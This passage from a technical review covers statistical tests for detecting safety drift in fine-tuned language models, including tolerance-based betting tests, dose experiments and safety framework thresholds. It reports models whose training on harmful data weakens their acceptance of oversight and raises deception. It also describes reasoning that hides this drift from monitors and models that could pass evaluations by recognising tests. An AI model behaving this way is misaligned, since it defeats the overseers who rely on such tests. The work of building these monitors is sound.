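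The bound often comes from convention. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points because the gap between its better and worse groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and also reports results for 3 and 7. The choice of bound can decide the result. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested twice how a commercial model treated company founders of different backgrounds. It ruled out a change as large as 0.2 standard deviations for five of nine biases, but could not rule out a change of 0.1 for any of them, partly because the study had too little data.

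These conventions do not work well for rare failures. A yes-or-no behaviour with a rate of 5% has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, so a bound of 0.2 standard deviations would let the compliance rate rise from 5% to 9.4%.

### An auditing test with a tolerance

Richter and colleagues combined a tolerance with continuous testing. They had in mind a company that keeps fine-tuning a model it has already checked, and a regulator that can access a certified model only through its software interface. Both want to know whether the distance between the old and new distributions of behaviour scores exceeds the tolerance, ε.

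A small neural network, φ, converts each behaviour score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than ½. If *b* is the baseline model's score on a prompt and *b′* is the current model's, the distance is the largest average value of φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*) that any such network can produce. The average is high when φ gives high numbers to scores typical of the baseline model and low numbers to scores typical of the current one. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, the distance is zero.

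The test then uses the betting principle behind e-processes:

1. Start with a wealth of 1 and an untrained network.
2. Give both models the same prompt and score their answers.
3. Multiply the wealth by the betting score, [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε).
4. If the wealth has reached 20 (for a 5% false alarm rate), raise an alarm and stop.
5. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and go on to the next prompt.

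Because the network learns only from earlier prompts, each bet is fixed before the new scores arrive. Dividing by exp(ε) creates the tolerance. If the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε). The wealth therefore doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

The division also slows detection, because it subtracts ε from the logarithm of the wealth at every prompt. Suppose the rate of a yes-or-no behaviour rises from 5% to 10%, and the two models' answers are independent. With ε at zero, the best possible bettor adds an average of 0.0091 to the logarithm per prompt and reaches a wealth of 20 after about 330 prompts, compared with about 560 when ε is 0.0038. With ε at 0.01, the wealth shrinks on average and the alarm may never go off, although the distance between the two distributions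 can be close to 0.05, five times the tolerance. Richter and colleagues present the test as certain to detect any distance above ε eventually, provided the network learns well enough, but this example shows that for tolerances above zero even a perfect network is sometimes not enough. The guarantee on false alarms still holds.

### What the experiments found

Richter and colleagues tried the zero-tolerance version of the test on three open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B). They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning it on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions along the way. The models continued passages from a public collection of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored the toxicity of their continuations. For Llama 3, they ran the test 48 times on each saved version, with up to 2,000 prompts per run. The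 test detected nearly 80% of changes even in the versions closest to the original, and needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more.

Comparing each original model with itself, using new random seeds, showed how often the test raised false alarms. In one set of 24 runs per model, it raised one for Llama 3 and none for the other two models. The conventional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every batch of prompts, raised two false alarms for each of two models. With so few runs, a test that raised no false alarms could still have a false alarm rate of nearly 12%, so the guarantee rests mainly on the mathematics.

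They next fine-tuned Llama 3 on five mixtures of ordinary tasks such as translation, mathematics and turning data into text. All five mixtures raised its average toxicity. With low tolerances and 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five models in all 24 runs. Detection rates fell as the tolerance approached each model's estimated distance from the original. In two cases where the tolerance exceeded that estimate, the test still raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs. If the true alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms in 24 runs would occur about 12% of the time, so this result could be due to chance or a poor estimate of the distance.

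In the last experiment, Richter and colleagues compared how well Llama 3 and Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages, translated between English and other languages. Aya averaged 0.297 on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, and Llama averaged 0.168. The test detected the difference in nearly all of the 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

### Do the tolerances measure harm?

Richter and colleagues took each tolerance from the distance between two things they could measure. For the yes-or-no example, the table shows how high the failure rate has to rise from 5% at each tolerance before the wealth begins to grow on average. These figures assume independent answers and a perfect bettor.

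| Tolerance (ε) | Comparison that set it | Failure rate above which wealth grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0038 | Llama 3 8B with different sampling settings | 8% |
| 0.0072 | Llama 3 8B with and without worked examples in the prompt | 9.4% |
| 0.0604 | The same comparison for Llama 3 70B | 21% |
| 0.076 | Llama 3 8B and a version tuned to refuse less | 24% |

For the smallest value, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, narrowed the range of candidate words and allowed longer answers. They chose settings that were realistic but different enough to change the model's behaviour somewhat. This is a reasonable way to define ordinary variation, because users might encounter such a change, but it doesn't show that the change is harmless. A different temperature would also have given a different tolerance.

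The second rule accepts any change no larger than the one caused by putting worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). This gave a tolerance of 0.0072 for the 8B model. The examples helped the 70B model much more, so its tolerance was eight times as large. With that tolerance, the test failed to distinguish Llama 3 70B from Aya-23-35B in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average score was 55% higher. The rule tolerates more change in models that respond more strongly to prompting, which has no obvious connection with safety.

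The less-refusing model comes closest to a measure of harm, since its makers deliberately weakened its refusals. But one of the five models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks was more toxic and lay further from the original. Using the less-refusing model's distance as the tolerance would also mean accepting any model that was no further from the original than one deliberately made less safe.

All these values share two further weaknesses. The distance doesn't show whether a model got better or worse, so the test can raise an alarm when a model improves, as it did for Aya-23-8B. The estimated distances for two of the corrupted versions also kept rising as the network was trained on more data, up to the limit of the available data, so an evaluator who estimated ε from more data would tend to get a more permissive test.

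A tolerance stated as a failure rate avoids both weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues' monitor uses one, so improvements do not trigger it. Such a tolerance can also be converted into a number of harmful answers. If a product receives 2,000 harmful requests a day, a tolerance of 1 percentage point means accepting 20 more harmful answers a day. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns automated risk decisions, similarly favours methods that target harmful shifts, because harmless ones should not set off a costly response.

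The models that Richter and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters. In the later *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) also train the bettor as data arrive, but they use a stored sample of normal data instead of running the baseline model in parallel, which helps when the old version is no longer available. In their experiments, 30 stored examples were enough to control false alarms, and monitors that learned what to look for detected shifts faster than fixed ones on three real datasets, including notes written by an AI assistant for doctors. However, their method tests for any change at all, so it does not settle how much change to accept.

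### Working back from the breach level

A tolerance connected with safety has to start from the breach level. By the time anyone acts on an alarm, the model will have drifted further, so the evaluator needs room for both the undetected drift and the drift that follows:

minimum detectable drift + (drift per week × weeks to detect and respond) ≤ breach level − baseline rate

In the example with 400 prompts, the baseline rate is 5% and the breach level is 10%, which leaves room for a rise of 5 percentage points. Suppose the model drifts by 0.5 points a week and the operator needs up to three weeks to detect and respond: up to a week until the next test, a week to score the answers and confirm the alarm, and a week to restore the earlier version. The model can drift by up to 1.5 points in that time, so the test has to detect a rise of 3.5 points. Its minimum detectable drift is 3.8 points, which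 is slightly too large.

Detecting a 3.5-point increase with 80% power and a one-sided 5% false alarm rate takes about 480 prompts per version if scatter is constant, or about 530 after allowing for the greater scatter at the higher rate. If the evaluator already knows the baseline rate precisely, about 240 new prompts are enough, assuming constant scatter. The next table uses the same assumption to show how the number of prompts needed changes with the speed of drift and response.

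| Drift per week (points) | Weeks to detect and respond | Drift the test must catch (points) | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 290 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 480 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 2.0 | 1,470 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 23,500 |
| 2.0 | 3 | None | No test is large enough |

A faster response can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. With drift of 1.5 points a week, cutting the delay from three weeks to one reduces the requirement from 23,500 prompts to 480. When the drift during the delay uses up the whole margin, the only remedies are a faster response or a lower baseline rate.

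Any tolerance also uses up part of the same margin. If the operator in the main example wants to ignore drifts of up to 1 point, only 2.5 points remain for statistical error, and the test needs about 940 prompts per version. With a tolerance of 2 points, it needs about 2,600. The tolerance must stay below 3.5 points, because at that level even a perfect test would leave too little time.

The calculation depends on the assumed rate of drift, which an operator can estimate only from past versions or from the early part of the current drift. It also assumes that the drift is gradual, but a single update can cross the whole margin, so the operator has to test updates before releasing them.

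An equivalence test is better for that decision. The operator calculates a 95% upper bound on the current compliance rate, adds the 1.5 points of possible later drift, and releases the model only if the total is below 10%. This needs no baseline run, because the breach level is a fixed rate. A model tested on 400 prompts passes if it complies with at most 25. A model that complied with 28 would fail, although the ordinary test would not flag it against a baseline that complied with 20.

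A model with a true rate of 8.5%, the highest that leaves room for three weeks of drift, passes the ordinary test about 29% of the time and the equivalence test about 6% of the time. However, the equivalence test also holds back about 10% of unchanged models, compared with 5% for the ordinary test. The operator can retest models that the equivalence test holds back, using more prompts.

### Alert levels in developers' safety frameworks

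AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. Some include an alert level below the level of concern, for much the same reason as the margin calculation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the most explicit, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack. It also sets "alert thresholds", meant to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" becomes too small, Google may test more often or move the thresholds.

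Checking whether such a buffer is adequate requires knowing the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level, how much capability is likely to grow between assessments, and the smallest change the evaluations can detect. The framework's account of alert thresholds gives none of these figures. Google can raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the risk remains acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This may be sensible when the original threshold was too cautious, but it carries the same danger as repeatedly resetting a baseline.

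Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, ConductAtlas's analysis of the document Google published with the model in February 2026. The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* notes that the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, had already reached the same alert thresholds, and criticises Google for giving only a brief summary of the tests. Once a model has crossed an alert threshold, that threshold gives no further warning as later models move closer to the critical level.

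Other developers define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. Its first version had four levels, from Low to Critical, and the second kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the change, argues that the lower levels helped people compare models that were not yet dangerous. OpenAI confirmed in a May 2026 post that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. None of these definitions states how small a change the developer's tests can detect.

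The reasons for choosing a particular level are often unclear too. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* noted that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its capability thresholds and had described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from the AI evaluation organisation METR, deals with this uncertainty by setting cautious thresholds, because simple benchmarks only approximate dangerous capabilities. Cautious thresholds leave a margin for error, but no one can tell whether that margin is large enough without an estimate of the error.

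Most of these levels also concern what a model can do, not how often it misbehaves. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry publication, reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind, although capabilities are only a proxy for risk. The forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) adds that thresholds based on the likelihood and severity of harm would measure risk directly, but are hard to apply reliably because future risks are uncertain.

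A model can drift towards complying with more harmful requests without becoming more capable. Under Google's framework, a later version of a released model needs a new critical capability assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if this could undermine the case for accepting its risks. Fine-tuning that only weakened the model's refusals would not meet the first condition. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is closer to what a drift test needs, because it measures behaviours related to malicious use and loss of control. To turn such measurements into a margin, an operator would still have to choose a breach level for each behaviour and find out how small a change the test can detect.

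## How is the smallest detectable drift measured on a particular model?

The margin calculation needs a figure for the smallest drift that the test can catch. A formula can predict it from the baseline rate and the number of prompts, but only if the evaluator knows how noisy the answers are. A formula also can't show whether the prompts would bring out the drift at all. The evaluator can settle both questions by experiment, first measuring an unchanged model repeatedly and then changing the model on purpose by a controlled amount:

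1. Fix the probes (test questions), the judge, the model's settings and the alarm threshold.
2. Run a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. Apart from chance, the difference should be zero.
3. Score the same answers twice to find how much of the noise comes from the judge. Most of the rest comes from the model.
4. Apply known doses, which are deliberate changes of controlled strength, such as fine-tuning on data in which 25% or 50% of the answers are harmful.
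5. Plot the share of tests that raise an alarm against the drift that each dose produces. This is the power curve.
6. Find the drift at which the curve reaches 80%, which is the minimum detectable drift.

If the horizontal axis shows the dose instead, the 80% point gives the smallest share of harmful data that the test will usually reveal. Running a full test hundreds of times at every dose takes a lot of compute, so evaluators often estimate the standard error from one set of runs and use it to calculate the 80% point. Kaplan did this in his October 2026 study of disposition drift.

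### Kaplan's probes and doses

Kaplan tested two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which cannot. He wrote 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six paraphrases, which makes 180 probes per set. A third set has 35 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, without paraphrases.

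Every version of a model answered every probe twice, and a larger Llama model classified the answers as aligned or not. Hedged answers counted as not aligned. To check the classifier, Kaplan labelled 20 answers himself and had an AI assistant label those and 40 more. The classifier matched these labels on 96% of the answers that took a clear position.

Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions, each with either a correct or a subtly harmful answer. The dose is the share of answers that are harmful. He tested 11 doses on Qwen, from 0% to 100%, and four on Llama. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, and each larger dose included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones. He measured drift from the model trained at the 0% dose instead of the original model, because fine-tuning on correct advice can also change behaviour.

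### Where the noise comes from

The null test compared two samples of the same model, for each of 40 model configurations and three sets of probes. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 3 of 120 cases. Chance alone would produce about six, so the test showed no excess of false positives.

When the classifier scored 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the main comparisons of self-interest, while the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96%. The rest came from real differences between versions that varied from question to question. Even where the classifier's share was 16%, removing its noise entirely would reduce the standard error by only about 8%, whereas doubling the number of questions would reduce it by 29%.

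Kaplan found much the same in the study from which he adapted the method, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which measured how far cheaper ways of running a model degrade its answers. The judge accounted for 8% of the variance. As a second kind of null test, Kaplan ran the model with speculative decoding, in which a smaller model proposes words and the full model accepts or rejects them. In theory this leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, so a difference in scores points to a fault in the software. The test exposed two such faults during development. An operator who moves a model to new software could use the same kind of test to check that the move has not changed the readings.

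Comparing two samples from one configuration misses some sources of noise. When Kaplan ran the original Qwen on different server instances, its readings varied by up to about 3 percentage points. His comparisons of Qwen with reasoning on used different instances, so he advises against treating differences of that size in those comparisons as drift.

### How small a drift the test could detect

The table gives the minimum detectable drift, in percentage points, for five comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no drift.

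| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful data and 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 0% and the original model | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% and 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: 0% and the original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama: sound financial advice and 0% | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

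The figures for self-interest differ mainly because the models have different baseline rates. With reasoning on, Qwen gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its answers vary little. The rate is about 85% for Qwen with reasoning off and about 63% for Llama. These lower rates alone would make the standard error about 1.6 times as large for Qwen with reasoning off and 2.2 times as large for Llama.

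In the comparisons of harmful versions, the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance by 2.4 to 3 with reasoning off but had little effect with reasoning on. Kaplan estimates that detecting a drift of 5 points in the noisier cases would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. The smallest detectable drift is largest for the harmful requests because there are only 35 of them.

For results that showed no detectable drift, Kaplan also reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. With reasoning on, the bound for self-interest at 75% harmful data is 2.9 points, or 4.3 for a second training run with a different random seed. With reasoning off, the bound at 25% harmful data is 9.2 points. Both count as "no significant change", but only the result with reasoning on rules out a drift of 5 points (leaving aside the variation between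 servers). The measured drift with reasoning off was 4.7 points, so the model had quite possibly changed, but 30 questions were too few to confirm it.

### Drift that reasoning conceals

The most important result concerns Qwen's reasoning setting. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of aligned answers about self-interest compared with the 0% version.

| Harmful share of the data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
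|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen looked unchanged until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data, but with reasoning off, the same parameters showed a drift that grew steadily with the share of harmful answers. A published trait-space monitor, which reads a model's internal activations, also showed the change growing with that share.

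Kaplan does not plot power against dose, but his confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of it if we treat the measured drifts as the true ones. With reasoning on, the chance of detecting the change is about 17% at a dose of 75% and about 95% at a dose of 90%, so it reaches 80% somewhere between those doses. With reasoning off, the chance is already about 37% at a dose of 25% and passes 80% at a dose of roughly 35%. Exactly where the jump occurs with reasoning on is uncertain, because Kaplan trained only one model at each of the 90%, 95% and 99% doses.

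With reasoning on, it takes more than twice the share of harmful data to trigger an alarm as with reasoning off, even though the minimum detectable drift is smaller (3.2 points versus 8.0). This is because reasoning shrinks the drift far more than it shrinks the noise. An evaluator who compared only the minimum detectable drift would therefore choose the wrong setting.

A little reasoning can hide most of the drift. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens. At a dose of 75%, the drift was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens, which is a few sentences. At 100%, the same amount of reasoning reduced the drift from 40 points to 20. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but the evidence is weak.

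Kaplan suggests several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed Qwen's direct answers more than its behaviour after reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the original safety training. A ceiling explains part of the effect, since reasoning raised even the 0% version from 84% to 97% aligned and left less room for differences. But it can't account for a gap of 30 points. Deliberate concealment looks unlikely, because Qwen gave an aligned answer after misaligned reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

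The smallest detectable drift also depends on how unfinished answers are handled. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded any answer that used up its 8,000 tokens and asked the question again. When he instead stopped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, he could detect a drift of about 4 points at a dose of 75%. A sensitivity figure therefore applies only to the settings used to measure it, including whether the model reasons, for how long, and what happens when it runs out of tokens. Kaplan recommends testing every reasoning model with reasoning on and off. Otherwise, an operator who switches reasoning off may be using the model in a mode where no one has measured its drift.

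### Do the judge's errors cancel out?

Kaplan argues that the judge in a drift test does not have to be more capable than the model, because the judge's constant bias cancels out in a comparison. He cites the null test as direct evidence.

The null test supports only part of this argument. Two samples from one model will show no difference on average under any judge, even one that labels answers at random. The test therefore confirms that a constant bias cancels, but not that the bias stays constant when the model changes, which a drift test requires.

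Kaplan's data include a possible exception. Some answers were based on a misreading of the question, such as taking it to be about the user, but the classifier still had to label them as aligned or not. Excluding these answers reduced the largest drifts only slightly, from 30.4 to 27.5 points at a dose of 75% with reasoning off. But three marginal results were no longer significant, including a difference between server instances that fell from 2.8 points to 0.3.

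Known doses are a better check, because a judge that labelled at random would show no drift at any dose. They can also show how much the judge misses. The classifier for medical advice flagged 77% of answers known to be harmful and none of the correct ones. At a dose of 100% with reasoning off, it labelled 54% of Qwen's medical answers as harmful. If it missed the same share of harmful answers there, about 70% of Qwen's answers were harmful.

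Adding a second judge does not reveal drift that is hidden when the model reasons. Kaplan had another model grade the answers from 1 to 7, and it also found no drift at a dose of 75% with reasoning on. Of the 0% version's answers, 97% already scored 7.

A model could also defeat the test by behaving well whenever it recognises one, and these probes are easy to recognise. Two AI judges rated them 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test. Among the questions about self-interest, the most test-like showed no less drift than the others, which is some evidence that recognising a test doesn't hide accidental drift. Kaplan did not test a model that hides drift deliberately.

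The study's other limits are considerable. Its main experiments cover three of the eight planned behaviours, only in chat conversations, with two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. He also calculated the minimum detectable drift and the equivalence bounds after the experiments instead of committing to them beforehand.

### Mixing the answers of two models

Fine-tuning a model at every dose takes time, and no one knows how much drift a dose will produce until they measure it. Evaluators can avoid both problems by replacing a known share of one model's answers with another's. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) did this with fictional reviews, news stories and tweets written by two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The study used measures such as word count and emotional tone to compare collections of these texts that differed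 slightly in the share each model had written.

The table shows how often the test detected the difference. The combined test uses all the measures, with a Bonferroni correction.

| Difference in mixture | Word count, 11,000 texts | Combined, 11,000 texts | Word count, 22,000 texts | Combined, 22,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 97% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
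| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 11,000 texts, the smallest difference the test reliably detected was 3% by word count and 4% with the combined measures. But the sudden drops to zero are suspicious, because a test at the 5% level should still flag about 5% of comparisons even when there is no difference. Dima and colleagues describe their samples as overlapping, and if two collections share most of their texts, much of the random difference between them disappears. With fresh texts, the detection rate would fall more gradually as the difference shrank, and detection at 3% would probably be less reliable than in the table.

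Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, drew power curves with fresh samples to test a way of catching companies that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper or altered version of the advertised model. For each of 100 prompts, they took one answer from the service and 100 from a trusted copy, and scored every answer by how predictable its words were to the trusted copy. They ranked the service's answer among the 100. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The researchers repeated the test 500 times at each share of substituted answers and summarised each curve by the area under it, which is 1 if the test always detects even a tiny share.

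For three hidden instructions designed to disable a model's safeguards, the area under the power curve was between 0.86 and 0.90. If power had jumped from 0 to 100% at a single point, an area of 0.9 would mean the jump happened at a share of 10%. For versions of Google's Gemma and of Mistral stored at 8-bit precision, the area was only 0.05, the same as a test with a 5% false alarm rate would give on an unchanged model.

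The same nominal change can also affect closely related models differently. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which introduced an earlier test of this kind, reports that 8-bit storage changed Llama 3 8B more than Llama 3.1 8B. Hardware also affects test results. When Zhu and colleagues moved an unchanged model to a different graphics processor, their test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials and the earlier test in 8% to 14%.

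These tests detect any change in the text, harmful or not, but an evaluator can also use mixing to calibrate a safety test. With reasoning off, Kaplan's 0% version of Qwen gave aligned answers to 87.8% of the self-interest probes and his 100% version to 44.8%. Replacing a tenth of the first version's answers with the second's would produce a drift of 4.3 points. An evaluator could draw thousands of such mixtures from stored answers and plot the whole power curve without training another model. However, real drift may not resemble these mixtures, because it could make every answer slightly worse rather than make a good model occasionally answer like a bad one.

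### What one overall score hides

Before the main study, Kaplan tried a broader set of probes covering seven behaviours. After Qwen was trained on entirely harmful advice, its overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its score on self-interest fell by about 18 points.

Averaging scores across behaviours makes drift harder to detect when it is concentrated in one behaviour. With seven equally noisy and independent behaviours, the average contains a seventh of the drift, while the noise falls only by a factor of √7. The minimum detectable drift is therefore 2.6 times as large as it would be with a single test of the behaviour that drifted. Testing all seven separately with a Bonferroni correction makes it only about 26% larger than with that single test.

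In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 models. Their benchmark, EMERGE, released in November 2026, has 3,202 test items and measures eight behaviours separately: abusive content; hostility to humans; help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; other dangerous content; deception; discrimination; hallucination; and sycophancy. When testing each fine-tuned model, it leaves out items on the subject of that model's training data.

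They report each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 40%, for example, is a shift of 0.25. The usual single score is the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions from Betley's group. It tracked the average shift fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single scores, the median gap on the behaviour where the two models differed most was 0.28, compared with 0.07 from resampling the test items for one model.

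A monitor based on the eight questions can also report no misalignment when a model's behaviour has shifted. Averaged across the eight models, training on insecure code and training on flawed mathematics both produced a score of 0.00 on those questions. But the code dataset shifted discrimination by 0.18, and the mathematics dataset shifted deception by 0.31. The unmodified models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of cases, so the shift in deception corresponds to roughly 9 to 17 percentage points.

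Some of the mismatch may have other causes. Domingues and colleagues did not ask the original models the eight questions, so they compared a final rate with a change. They also trained each model only once on each dataset and used AI judges to score the answers.

### Do artificial doses resemble natural drift?

Wang and colleagues call training on synthetic incorrect data "an artificial experimental setting", but they describe several ways similar drift could arise in practice. A company might fail to remove bad answers from its training data, or an attacker might plant them. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of training on harmless text written by people.

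Their own dose experiments with GPT-4o show that the result depends heavily on the training data. With 6,000 examples in each case, misalignment became visible when 25% of health answers were subtly wrong, but only when 75% of coding answers were insecure. The result depends just as much on the model. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, the same 13 datasets produced an average shift of 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. A test that detects 25% contamination in one model may therefore miss it in another, so evaluators have to repeat the dose experiments on the model they care about.

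Even on the same model, a repeated dose can have an unexpected effect if the conditions change. In his earlier study, Kaplan checked the instrument by including two shortcuts whose harm to quality he had already measured. Both did about twice as much harm as he had predicted, which he attributes to a different way of sampling answers and the addition of harder problems.

Natural contamination may also be harder to find than Kaplan's doses. He mixed harmful and correct answers to the same kind of medical question, so nothing in a question indicated which kind of answer to give. In practice, bad data may come from a single source or concern a single topic. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmful fish recipes (10% to 30%) and harmless recipes without fish. A model trained on the 20% mixture appeared aligned on standard questions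 but misbehaved when the questions mentioned fish or the sea. An evaluator would learn little about this kind of drift from a power curve based only on standard questions, however many were used.

The order of the data can also matter. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen from about 13% to 0.1%. An evaluator who spreads harmful examples evenly through the training data may therefore produce more drift than a company that trains on its bad data early and its good data last.

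Kaplan measures drift from the 0% version, which was trained only on correct medical advice, so the measurement also excludes any drift caused by that training. With reasoning off, the 0% version of Qwen refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original model. For Llama the fall was 19 points. Excluding these losses is sensible in an experiment on harmful data, but an operator deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model has to compare it with the version that passed the safety tests.

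Drift from long use may take yet another form. When Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each probe, the original Qwen's answers showed no detectable drift. But the model reached its token limit before answering 55 of 790 probes, compared with none when the earlier exchanges were correct. A monitor that scores only completed answers would miss these failures.

Kaplan suggests that a company about to fine-tune a model on its own data use those data as the dose. The company trains the model twice at the same size and settings, once with the questionable part of the data and once without it. It then runs the probes on both versions and on the original model.

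## Does a more sensitive test give a better safety warning?

Kaplan needed hundreds of answers and a judge to detect drifts of several percentage points. Other tests detect far smaller changes for a few cents or dollars a year, because they check for any difference in a model's output, whether or not it is related to safety. Such a test won't necessarily give the earliest warning of a safety problem, because it can pick up harmless changes and still miss dangerous ones that are harder to detect.

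*Model Equality Testing* gives the general form of a test for any change. The evaluator collects answers from a reference model (distribution P) and from the service under test (distribution Q), then tests whether P = Q. If both sets of answers come from one service at different times, the test detects drift. To compute the drift score, called the maximum mean discrepancy, the evaluator represents each answer by its features, averages the features over each set of answers, and squares the distance between the two averages.

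The choice of features determines what an alarm means. If the only feature is whether an answer is correct, the test can detect only a change in accuracy. If the only feature is compliance, the score for each prompt is the squared difference between two compliance rates, so the test serves as a safety test but misses every other kind of change. An evaluator can also choose features that distinguish every possible answer from every other. Such a test will detect any difference given enough samples, but it has little power in small samples, where no two answers may be identical.

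The paper's best-performing test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The models continued 25 excerpts from Wikipedia, about ten times each. The test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or watermarked (altered so that the provider can later recognise its own output). In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each.

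The test also detected fine-tuning on an unrelated subject. After one pass through 1,000 examples of code, Llama 3 8B continued the Wikipedia excerpts differently enough that the test raised an alarm more than half the time. An evaluator can therefore detect training without guessing its subject, but the alarm does not show whether that training made the model more dangerous.

### Tracking log probabilities

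A token's log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that token coming next. It is −0.69 for a probability of 50% and −6.9 for 0.1%. Some providers return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, which makes it much easier to detect small changes. An evaluator would need about 39,000 sampled answers from each version to detect that a token's probability has risen from 50% to 51%. With log probabilities, the evaluator can see the rise directly, apart from some noise.

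The noise exists because identical requests can produce slightly different log probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to how busy the server is. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of its additions. Users cannot see how many other requests are in the batch, so the variation looks random to them.

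Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, treat this variation as ordinary statistical noise. They send the model the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities that come with it. In their main tests they did this ten times for each version. They then averaged each token's log probability over the ten replies and calculated the drift score:

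S = (1/m) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

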